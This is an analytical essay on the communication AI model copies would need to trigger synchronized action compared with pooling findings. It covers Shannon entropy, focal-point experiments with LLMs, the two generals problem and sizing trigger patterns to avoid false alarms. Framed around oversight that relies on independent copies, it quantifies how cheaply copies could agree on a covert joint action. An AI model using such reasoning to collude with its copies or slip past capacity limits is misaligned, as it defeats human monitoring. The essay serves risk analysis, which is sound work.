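# How much communication AI copies need to act at the same moment, and how much to learn and plan together

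## Acting at once and adapting together: what is being compared

Coordination among AI copies is joint behaviour by several running instances of one model. A company that offers a large language model usually runs many copies of it at once. The copies have the same weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds), but each works from its own context, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier steps of its own task. Developers often rely on copies working independently, for example when one checks another's output, so it matters how much contact they would need to act as a group.

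Copies can act together in two ways. In synchronized action, several copies do something they are already able to do, at the same time or on the same cue. For example, office staff who have already learnt the route and the assembly point leave when the fire alarm rings. The alarm is a trigger, a signal or event on which a prepared action begins, and it signals only when to leave. In joint adaptation, several copies change what they do in response to what the others have found or done. For example, one mountain rescue team radios that the snow on the east ridge is unbroken, another reports a glove by the stream, and the leader moves everyone to the stream. The leader could not have planned that order in advance because it depends on what the teams found.

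### Bits and the shared prior

Information theory supplies the unit for comparing the two. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set meaning aside and treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, so that its size depends on what else the sender might have sent. A bit, a word that J. W. Tukey suggested, is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Two bits settle a choice among four options, three bits a choice among eight, and in general N equally likely options take log₂ N bits. When some options are likelier than others, the average falls to the entropy

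H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain.

Everything that copies have in common before they exchange anything, including weights, training and instructions, is their shared prior. To agree, they need to communicate only enough to resolve the uncertainty that this prior leaves. Shannon called this quantity conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about one thing that remains when another is known. Suppose that there are eight possible plans, and that the copies' common instructions make one of them 90% likely while the other seven share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is then about 0.75 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight were equally likely. (A single yes or no still takes one binary digit, so the saving appears over many choices.) If the instructions already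 fix the plan, the copies don't need to communicate to agree on it.

Shannon notes that telegraph companies let a customer send a standard birthday or anniversary greeting, a sentence or two long, as a short run of numbers. This worked because both offices had the same list of greetings. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* carried the idea further in 1951. He had a reader guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and wrote a dash for each correct guess and the right letter for each wrong one. In one passage of 129 letters the reader got 89 right, which left 40 letters and a row of dashes. An identical twin of the reader could rebuild the whole passage from these by making the same guesses, though the twin would have to be "mathematically, not just biologically identical". Copies of a language model come close to this, as long as they predict from the same preceding text.

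*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) shows that separated parties can produce any joint pattern of actions without sending messages, provided they all see the same random bits and have agreed beforehand how to act on them. They could generate these bits, known as common randomness, by feeding the same time stamp into the same random-number generator. But if outside events set one party's action X, and a second party's action Y must depend on it, the first party has to send at least I(X;Y) bits per action, averaged over a long run. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing X reveals on average about Y. For instance, if chance sends one copy to one of eight doors each day, and a second copy must always go to the same door, the first must send three bits a day however much they plan, because they can't know the door in advance.

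### A worked example with 1,000 copies

Suppose 1,000 copies all hold the same eight prepared plans, each equally likely to be chosen. Naming one plan takes 3 bits, and naming one of the 8,760 hours in a year takes log₂ 8,760, or about 13 bits. One announcement of about 16 bits is therefore enough to specify what every copy should do and when. Naming the exact second would add fewer than 12 bits.

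Suppose one copy writes up a finding in 2,000 words. The number of bits needed to send it depends on how predictable English is. Shannon used guessing experiments to estimate the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters, which is why one bit is the usual round figure. Language models can now replace the human guessers, because a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 short stories and found an average of 2.56 nats per token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. At three to four characters per token, the average works out to 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

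English words average 4.5 letters. With spaces and some punctuation, a 2,000-word finding runs to about 12,000 characters, so encoding it takes roughly 12,000 bits, though Shannon's bounds allow anything from 7,200 to 15,600. The figure may be higher for a technical finding, because Shannon observed that readers guess scientific writing somewhat less well than ordinary literary prose, and text full of measurements would presumably be harder still. But Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the number of bits per character keeps falling slowly as the preceding text grows, out to about 10,000 characters in many kinds of text, so the last page of a long write-up takes slightly fewer bits than the first.

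On these figures, one finding takes about 750 times as many bits as the plan and the hour together. If each of the 1,000 copies writes one finding, the total is 12 million bits, and every copy has about two million words to read. The copies need to settle the plan and the hour only once, but findings keep arriving as long as the work continues, and a later finding may overturn an earlier one that half the copies have already acted on.

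### Five things that "bandwidth" can mean

Bandwidth is the number of bits a channel carries per unit of time, and the most it can carry reliably is its capacity. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols. Each symbol represents five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits per second, whether or not anybody has that much to send. People also use the word loosely for several other properties, which are distinct in the case of the 1,000 copies.

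Total bits and rate are the easiest to confuse. The total is the number of bits that must be sent, and the rate determines how long sending them takes. The plan and hour need 16 bits, and a finding needs 12,000. Over a channel that carries one bit per second, the plan and hour take 16 seconds, one finding takes three hours and twenty minutes, and a thousand findings take about 139 days. A cap on the rate only slows the findings, but a cap on the total, such as one short note per copy, would stop them from being sent at all.

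Delay is the time between sending and receiving. A van full of hard drives has an enormous rate but a delay of a day. That delay is harmless for a plan set for next month, but it would be ruinous for the rescue party, because each team's next move depends on the last radio call. By the time the van arrived, another team would have searched the same gully.

Reliability is the chance that a message arrives as it was sent. English is so redundant that a reader can often restore a text with many of its letters missing. A short 16-bit code without redundancy is more fragile, because one flipped bit can change the plan or the hour it specifies. Adding five check bits is enough to correct any single flipped bit, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of how each copy can be sure that the others received the message.

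The last property is the direction of communication. A trigger can travel one way, from a single sender to every copy. A date or public event can also serve as the trigger, and copies that can all see it don't need to communicate with one another. Joint adaptation needs many-to-many communication, because any copy may discover something the others need to know. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a message board of this type, on which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, not all running the same model, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

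### Acting alike without coordinating

Copies may also do the same thing without coordinating, because they are identical. If 1,000 copies fill in the same ambiguous form, most may misread the same box because they have the same weights and read the same words. In coordination, a copy's choice depends on what it expects the others to do or learns they have done. A rough test is whether the copy would have chosen differently if it had expected the others to choose differently, and the copies that misread the form would not have.

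Experimenters can separate agreement that comes from similarity from agreement that comes from trying to coordinate by changing the instruction. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed with one another more than people did when the instruction was only to pick an answer, but that this lead narrowed when the instruction was to coordinate. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from their similarity.

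Mutual information cannot distinguish likeness from coordination. Over many questions, two copies' answers may be strongly dependent even if the copies never communicated, and cutting every channel between them would not change that. The distinction hardly matters for some purposes, since a thousand identical mistakes made in the same hour can do as much damage whether or not the copies agreed to make them. But likeness makes it harder to divide up work, because identical copies in identical situations would all choose the same task unless something distinguished them, such as a serial number, a difference in context or a message. Cuff and colleagues ask how much one person must tell two others so that each of the three takes a different one of three tasks, when the first person's task has been assigned at random.

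### The thesis in three claims

These ideas come from separate literatures. Put together, they suggest a thesis about AI copies that consists of three claims:

- Triggers are cheap: copies with a large shared prior need very few bits, and sometimes none, to begin a prepared action together.
- Adaptation is expensive: copies that pool discoveries and revise a common plan must keep sending whatever the others could not have predicted.
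- Different channels therefore matter for each: a limit on capacity that would cripple joint adaptation may barely affect synchronized action.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) supports the claim about triggers in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which concerns programs that handle confidential data. He argues that agents with enough common background can already agree, without any message, on which fact is worth signalling, so a channel of negligible capacity, in the extreme case one bit, may still be enough to select an outcome. The argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. It also leaves open how the agents got their prepared plans. Three bits pick out one of eight plans only if every copy already holds all eight, and at 2,000 words each the plans amount to some 96,000 bits that training, instructions or earlier messages had to deliver. If the copies worked out the plans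 among themselves, they had already done the communication needed to adapt together before the trigger was sent.

For adaptation, 12,000 bits is the size of a text, and the other copies may need much less information than that. If they all know the same eight methods and the finding is that the fifth one works, three bits are enough to identify it. Copies of one model might often be able to share findings in so few bits, since a brief hint could let each of them reconstruct the rest of an argument. They could not reconstruct a measurement, or an event that only one of them witnessed. The second claim largely depends on how much real findings can be shortened in this way, which is an empirical question.

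The third claim needs a gap between the two amounts of communication, so that a practical limit could allow the smaller and block the larger. Schroeder de Witt gives some reason to expect one. In his setting, ordinary reductions in capacity often remain effective when the harm is spread over many bits, but not when it depends on a few. But 12 million bits is only 1.5 megabytes, smaller than many photographs, and an ordinary network would carry the thousand findings as easily as the trigger. A limit of a few thousand bits per copy would allow the trigger and block the write-up, but it would also block most of the legitimate work for which people connect copies.

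## Choosing the same answer without a message

Copies that cannot exchange messages may still choose the same option if it stands out to all of them. An option that each party expects the others to choose is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked his students when and where in New York they would try to meet a stranger if neither could contact the other beforehand. The American Economic Association reports that many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling told *Region Focus* (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating.

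Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. If they guess at random, they will match once in a hundred tries on average. Each of the 100 matching pairs is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own answer, and standard game theory gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. Yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon and colleagues note. With a shared focal point, they don't need to send a message naming the number, which would take about 6.6 bits.

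Economists disagree about how people choose the same answer without communicating. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested two theories. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players share beliefs about which option people lean towards before thinking about it, and choose accordingly. According to team reasoning, each player asks what the two of them should do as a team. One experiment supported team reasoning and the other cognitive hierarchy theory, and *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) still treats the question as open. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, copies of one model have an advantage over strangers, because a copy's own leaning is good evidence of how the others lean.

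In Aharon and colleagues' formal account, each player gives every option a salience score, and the focal point is the option with the highest score. Players who score the options differently may have different focal points. If their scores are identical, they will agree whenever one option scores highest, but they need a shared way to break ties. Copies of one model score options almost identically, so their main difficulty should be ties and near-ties.

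### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues compared models with around 50 people whom Bardsley and colleagues had tested in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. Participants simply chose an option under the "pick" instruction, guessed what a randomly assigned partner would choose under "guess", and tried to choose the same option as the partner under "coordinate". Aharon and colleagues put the same questions to more than 20 models, running each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random answer orders. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

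They measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from the group chose the same option:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If ten players split 7, 2 and 1, the sum is 7×6 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 44. Dividing by 10×9 = 90 gives 0.49, so two players picked at random from the ten match about half the time, even though seven chose the same option. The normalised index multiplies CI by the number of options available. Random choice then scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

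These are the average normalised scores for people and for two of the model families, with no extra guidance in the prompt:

| City | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
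| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Telling people to coordinate raised their scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham compared with letting them pick freely. It raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29, so the models already showed most of their agreement when picking freely.

When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham on guessing and coordinating. Restricting the group to one family raised agreement because related models give less varied answers. According to the appendix, people in Nottingham still lead the single families on both instructions, but the scores above show them ahead only of Qwen, and by only 0.04 on coordinating. A family is also more varied than a set of copies, since the Llama family here consists of three different models. Copies of one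 model should on average agree at least as often as a family does, because mixing several models' answers can only make the answers more varied.

Aharon and colleagues also chart scores for the closed models GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the appendix, but treat them as a complement to the main study. Their conclusions therefore rest mostly on open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 and may understate what newer systems can do.

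### Where the models failed, and why reasoning did not help

The models failed mostly because the wrong answers stood out to them. One Nottingham question offered five times of the week, and people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people guessed 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. On a question about prizes, people coordinated on winning money and scored 4.33 out of 5, meaning two participants matched 87% of the time. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or 54%.

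A choice that looks strange to people may still work among copies. If every copy notices that 1979 is prime and picks it for that reason, they will agree as reliably as people who pick 2000. The result for Nottingham is therefore stronger evidence against coordination between models and people than against coordination among copies.

Models also tended to choose the first option listed, often assuming that another model would do the same. This failed in the experiment because Aharon and colleagues shuffled the lists. Copies that received the same list in the same order would all choose the same option this way, so the measured scores may understate how well they would coordinate.

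Aharon and colleagues expected more reasoning to help, because earlier work had found that it helps people. They varied the reasoning setting of the two GPT-oss models between low, medium and high, and found no clear improvement and sometimes a decline. The larger model's logs contain increasingly elaborate arguments that end in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. With high reasoning and a prompt about local culture, the larger model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. More reasoning may have failed to help partly because two copies can diverge at many points in a long chain of reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

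A sentence of guidance helped more than extra reasoning. When asked to choose as people from Nottingham would, the models picked Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 on the coordinate version. This cultural prompt did not help on a question that listed four American states and Ontario, where people favoured Florida. But when the prompt recommended the option most unlike the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario. Such guidance adds to the shared prior, and the prompt's author has to supply it before the copies separate.

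Copies sometimes need to take different roles, and this too can work without messages if something in the situation distinguishes them. In the Bargaining Table game, two players at different positions on a board each decide which of them should get each of several discs. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two people together earned 51.5 points over ten games. With a language model in one seat, the total was about 61, close to the 66 for an agent in the same seat that gave each disc to the nearer player. In the other seat, that agent reached 76. The models played with recorded human choices, so the result doesn't show how two copies would do with each other. A larger model did better than a smaller one, but more reasoning again made little difference.

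### From matching pairs to a hundred copies

A large group can have a high coordination index and still rarely be unanimous. Suppose each copy picks the focal option with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Two copies will both pick it about 90% of the time (0.95²), but a hundred copies will all pick it only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). For an even chance of unanimity, each copy would need to pick the focal option 99.3% of the time in a group of a hundred, and 99.93% of the time in a group of a thousand.

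The best results with added guidance come close to these levels. The Saturday-night score of 4.74 corresponds to about 97% of answers on one option. At that rate, a hundred independent copies would all agree about 7% of the time. The models scored 4.96 on Ontario when they only had to pick, which corresponds to 99.6%. A hundred independent copies would then all agree about two times in three.

Whether every copy must take part depends on the action. If the action needs at least 90 of the 100 copies, and each copy takes part with probability 0.95, it succeeds about 99% of the time. If the action fails when even one copy is missing, a copy can't tell from the focal point alone whether all the others have chosen that point too, which is partly a problem of common knowledge.

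The calculation assumes that the copies choose independently, which they can do even when they share weights. The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Copies with the same weights and the same prompt have the same probabilities, but each makes its own draw, as if they were all tossing identical coins. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), Llama-3.1-70B chose between the letters Q and M 10,000 times with no history to go on, and picked Q 49.2% of the time. At that rate, 24 copies would all choose the same letter about once in eight million attempts. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A. Shared weights therefore produce much agreement only when they strongly favour one option.

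Independence fails if the copies share the draw, for example by using the same random seed (a form of common randomness), or if the software always takes the most probable token. It can also appear to fail when 0.95 is an average over many questions. If every copy picks the focal option on 19 questions out of 20 and none does on the remaining one, the average is still 0.95, but a hundred copies all pick the focal option on 95% of the questions instead of 0.6%. The same average is compatible with any figure between those two, so an experimenter who wants to predict unanimity has to look at each question separately. A copy that has just read a different document may also have different probabilities.

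### What a little exchange adds

When no option stands out, a small amount of feedback can produce agreement. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the published version of the letters study, describes groups of 24 agents all running the same model. The researchers repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each agent named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, including its partners' letters, but its prompt did not mention a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the group settled on a single letter, by the fifteenth round for three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged.

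An agent that sees which of ten letters its partner chose receives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. If each agent plays about one game per round, it has received no more than about 50 bits by round 15, whereas a 2,000-word finding contains about 12,000 bits.

In the preprint's two-letter version, agreement built up as agents kept their letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). These rules treated the two letters almost alike, but the agents' responses to longer histories favored M. By the third game they chose M 56% of the time, and the groups then tended to settle on it. Testing a single copy would not have predicted this. Agents that never changed their letter could also overturn an established convention if they made up a large enough share of the group, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

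Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed anything new. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move is to repeat a successful choice. The agents may therefore have reproduced what their training data said about such games. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models treated the game as having only one partner. If the agents had kept their first successful letter, the group would have stayed divided, because different pairs would have settled on different letters. The dispute matters less for counting bits, because knowledge of coordination games from training is part of the shared prior, but a copy cannot use it to work out which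 of two evenly matched letters the others have started to use.

Larger groups can run into a limit. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) describes a critical group size beyond which consensus becomes exponentially unlikely. In these experiments an agent sees its peers' opinions and adopts the majority's with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the majority's lead as a fraction of the group and β is the strength of its pull. In a group split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the split. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time and the majority grows. Consensus therefore requires β to be above 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-analyses the results, gives a critical size of about 50 for Llama-3-70B and at least about 1,000 for more capable models, and attributes the limit to how well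 a model perceives the majority.

Messages do not guarantee agreement either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents tried to settle on a number when every agent could message every other and none had a stake in which number they chose. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was faulty or hostile, and became less reliable as groups grew. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. The agents in the letters study had an easier task, because they chose from a fixed list and never had to decide whether the whole group had finished.

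How useful a message is also depends on whether the parties share a way to interpret it. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four standard games about cooperation. The agents could send ordinary English, numbers with no agreed meaning, or nothing, and some pairs instead saw random numbers. Each agent had a cooperative or a selfish personality.

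Cooperative pairs cooperated fully in all four games whatever the channel, so they didn't need messages. When games were played once, the channel made little difference in Harmony, where cooperating is always the better choice. Buscemi and colleagues could discern no difference in Snowdrift, where each player would rather the other cooperated. English and decimal numbers both reduced cooperation in mixed pairs in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays best but is risky alone, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting. There, English increased cooperation between two selfish agents, but numbers did not. Over ten rounds, English led to more cooperation than the other conditions for mixed pairs in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, while decimal numbers led to about as much as random numbers.

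### Facts that only one copy holds

A focal point helps copies agree on an answer, but they cannot use it to tell whether the answer is right. Aharon and colleagues gave models maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked where each hiker was likely to be. Across all the cases, the best prompt about salient places reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It helped more in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker was found near an obvious feature, such as a trail junction or a lake, but even there the average error fell only from 2,580 to 2,410 metres.

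Discussion doesn't solve the problem if nobody in the group knows the missing fact. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with language-model agents that started from the participants' answers. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairer comparisons, but their consensus did not indicate whether they were right.

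Suppose a hiker is equally likely to be in any of eight gullies, and one copy has seen the hiker's glove in one of them. A hundred copies that all choose the gully nearest the car park will agree every time, but they'll search the right one only one time in eight. To do better, they need a message from the copy that saw the glove.

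## Agreeing when to act: the coordinated attack problem

The copy that saw the glove can send a message, but it may not know whether the others received it. This hardly matters if each searcher is useful alone. But suppose the hiker is at the foot of a cliff and two teams must work together to lift him out. A team that climbs down alone will be stranded too. Each team then needs to have the message and to know that the other team has it and will act on it.

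### The two generals

Computer scientists study this difficulty as the coordinated attack problem, or two generals' problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses describe two divisions of an army camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no initial plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or captured. On this night, he gets through every time. Halpern and Moses ask how long the generals will take to arrange an attack.

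The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and General B receives it. But A doesn't know this, and B would not attack without the message, so A waits for a confirmation. B sends one but can't tell whether it arrived. Since A won't attack without the confirmation, B waits for A to confirm receiving it, and so on.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough, by induction on the number delivered before the attack. If the messenger delivers none, B doesn't know about the attack, so the generals can't attack together. Suppose that k messages are not enough, but some plan works with k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan guarantees that the generals attack together, so the receiver must attack too, even if the last message is lost. Then k messages would have been enough,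 which contradicts the assumption.

The generals lack common knowledge. Eφ means "everyone knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. φ is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k. Halpern and Moses show that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, but each message that arrives adds at most one level of E. *Common knowledge revisited* gives their more general result that, if delivery isn't guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge without any messages.

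The proof doesn't depend on the length of the messages. A's first message could be a single bit meaning "dawn", and the generals would be no worse off than if they exchanged whole battle plans. Making a trigger as short as possible therefore doesn't prevent failure, because the copies that receive it still have no assurance that the others will act. However, the proof assumes that the generals require complete certainty, and most people would accept less.

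### The electronic mail game

Settling for less is harder than it looks, as Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed with an example that he calls paradoxical. Two players, here Ann and Ben, each choose whether to hold or go. On ordinary days they do best if both hold, and on rare days they do best if both go. A player who goes alone always loses more than the pair could have gained by matching. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, a player's payoffs are:

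| Day | Your choice | Other player holds | Other player goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hold | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Go | −2 | 0 |
| Rare | Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | Go | −2 | 1 |

Only Ann learns which kind of day it is. On a rare day, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's, and his automatically confirms it. Hers then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message is lost. Suppose one day in ten is rare and each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Dozens of messages typically get through on a rare day, and the average is 99. Each player can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

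Suppose that Ann holds on ordinary days, as she sensibly would. If Ben receives nothing, the day is almost certainly ordinary, so he holds. Now suppose that the day is rare and Ann's computer has sent its first message but received no reply. Either her message went missing, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went missing, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly likelier, at 50.25%, and in that case Ben is holding. If Ann goes, she can expect at best

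0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51

whereas holding gives her 0. So she holds, although she knows that the day is rare.

If Ben's computer confirmed Ann's message and then received nothing further, Ben can work out that his confirmation probably went missing. In that case Ann is in the position just described and holds, so Ben holds too. The same argument applies to Ann after two messages, to Ben after two, and so on for any number. Even after fifty confirmations both players hold, because the sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. They therefore hold on every rare day and lose the gain they could have had by going together.

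*Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing, and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### How the generals could manage

The automatic confirmations are what keep the players from acting together in Rubinstein's game. Suppose the computers send only the first message. On a rare day, Ann is then 99% sure that Ben has it. If he goes whenever he receives it, her expected payoff from going is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. When Ben receives the message, he can be sure that Ann is going. Both can therefore go, and Ann goes alone on only 1% of rare days. With automatic confirmations, a missing reply at each stage leaves a player just under 50% sure that the other received the last message. With these payoffs, going is worthwhile only if the other player goes with a probability above two thirds. In general, the threshold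 is L/(L + M), where M is the gain from going together and L is the loss from going alone. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a player must be more than 99.9% sure that the other will go.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed common p-belief as a form of near-certainty that can replace common knowledge in coordination. A long but finite chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" is a poor substitute, as Rubinstein's players find. An event E is common p-belief if some event F has happened and, whenever F happens, everyone is at least p sure of F and at least p sure of E. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) stresses the practical advantage that nobody has to check an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) summarises the result by saying that people with common belief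 behave in approximately the same way as people with common knowledge.

For example, suppose a third party sends the same announcement separately to two copies, and each has a 99% chance of receiving it. If both receive it, each is 99% sure that the other has it, so the announcement is common 0.99-belief. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a similar third party to Rubinstein's game, a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action, provided messages are lost rarely enough given the payoffs.

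A thousand copies need more reliable communication than two. If each has a 1% chance of missing an announcement, about ten will miss it, and the chance that all thousand receive it is about 1 in 23,000. If the sender transmits it three times and losses are accidental and independent, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of missing all three, and the chance that all thousand receive at least one is 99.9%. Sending a 16-bit announcement of a plan and an hour three times takes only 48 bits.

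An enemy who chooses which messengers to capture can capture all three. Randomized protocols limit his chance of making one general attack alone, but they take longer. Suppose General A secretly draws a random number from 1 to 100 and includes it in the first message. The generals then exchange confirmations, up to 100 trips in all, and each keeps count of the latest trip he knows was completed. At the end, each attacks if his count is at least as high as the secret number. Once a message has arrived, the two counts differ by exactly one, so one general attacks alone only if the secret number equals the higher count. An enemy who can't read the messages has at most a 1% chance of causing this, whichever messenger he stops. But 100 trips take more than four days, and using only ten would raise the risk to 10%. The enemy can also make it likely that neither general attacks by stopping a messenger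 early.

A public event avoids the chain of confirmations. Halpern and Moses explain why with a puzzle about muddy children, who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy. Their father announces to them together that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are. Both children already knew that somebody was muddy, but Alice couldn't be sure that Bob knew, because if she were clean he would see no mud. After the announcement, she can infer from Bob's silence at the first question that he does see mud, which must be on her forehead. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer the second question correctly. If the father had told each child privately, they would never have worked it out.

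Groups can also get common knowledge by belonging to the same community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means and know that the others know. Halpern and Moses compare this to information that designers put into computers before connecting them. Training and common instructions could do the same for copies of a model, as long as the copies know that they share them. If they are all instructed to begin at noon on 1 March, they don't need a messenger. They may still disagree about the time by a second or two, and Halpern and Moses show that practical systems cannot guarantee exactly simultaneous action. But it is often possible to ensure that everyone acts within a fixed interval. A copy also can't be certain that the others are running at noon, so it has to rely on near-certainty here too.

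### The BBC messages of June 1944

The French Resistance received its signals for the Normandy landings in this public way. After its evening news, the BBC's French service read out "personal messages", odd phrases that meant nothing to most listeners. The best-known pair, from a poem by Paul Verlaine, was meant for a network that sabotaged railways. On 1 June 1944 the BBC broadcast the poem's opening, which warned the network to expect a landing within about two weeks. On the evening of 5 June it broadcast the continuation, which meant the landing was imminent and the sabotage should begin. The BBC also read out hundreds of phrases for other networks that evening.

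Picking one night out of fourteen took only log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. The Resistance also had separate plans for cutting railways, telephone lines, roads and electricity, and choosing which to carry out took at most four more bits. The broadcast could be this short because planners in London had spent months choosing targets, agents and couriers had taken instructions to the groups, and aircraft had dropped explosives. Even if one group's instructions had been only 2,000 words long, they would have taken about 12,000 bits at about 6 bits per English word, some 3,000 times as many as the choice of night.

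The saboteurs could not confirm a broadcast in time, but they did not need to. A group that cut its railway line alone still delayed the trains on it, so it lost much less than a general who attacks alone. The Allied troops were also coming whether or not the neighbouring group heard the broadcast. German intelligence knew what the Verlaine lines meant and heard the second part, but could learn from it only that the landing was near, because the details of place and target were in the earlier exchanges.

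### False alarms

A copy can also see a trigger that nobody sent. Suppose 1,000 copies each make a million observations, such as reading a line of text, and look for one particular pattern of b bits. That gives a billion chances of an accidental match. If every pattern is equally likely, each observation matches with probability 2⁻ᵇ. To keep the chance of any false alarm to one in a million, the copies need

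10⁹ × 2⁻ᵇ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so b ≥ log₂ 10¹⁵ ≈ 49.8

or 50 bits in practice. A one-bit pattern would produce half a billion false alarms, a 16-bit pattern about 15,000, and a 30-bit pattern about one. The requirement grows slowly with the size of the group, since a million copies would need only 60 bits.

A trigger that needs few bits can therefore still need more than one. The 16-bit trigger takes 66 bits if another 50 are added to make it unmistakable. Longer patterns are also more likely to be damaged. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, a 16-bit pattern arrives intact 85% of the time, but a 50-bit pattern only 61%.

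The 50 bits measure how unlikely the pattern is to appear by accident, not its length. At about one bit per character, an ordinary English sentence of nine or ten words would be enough, but a famous quotation of that length would not, because people repeat it. The continuation of the Verlaine poem is about 40 letters long, yet any radio programme about French poetry might have included it. It worked as a signal because the saboteurs listened for it only among the personal messages.

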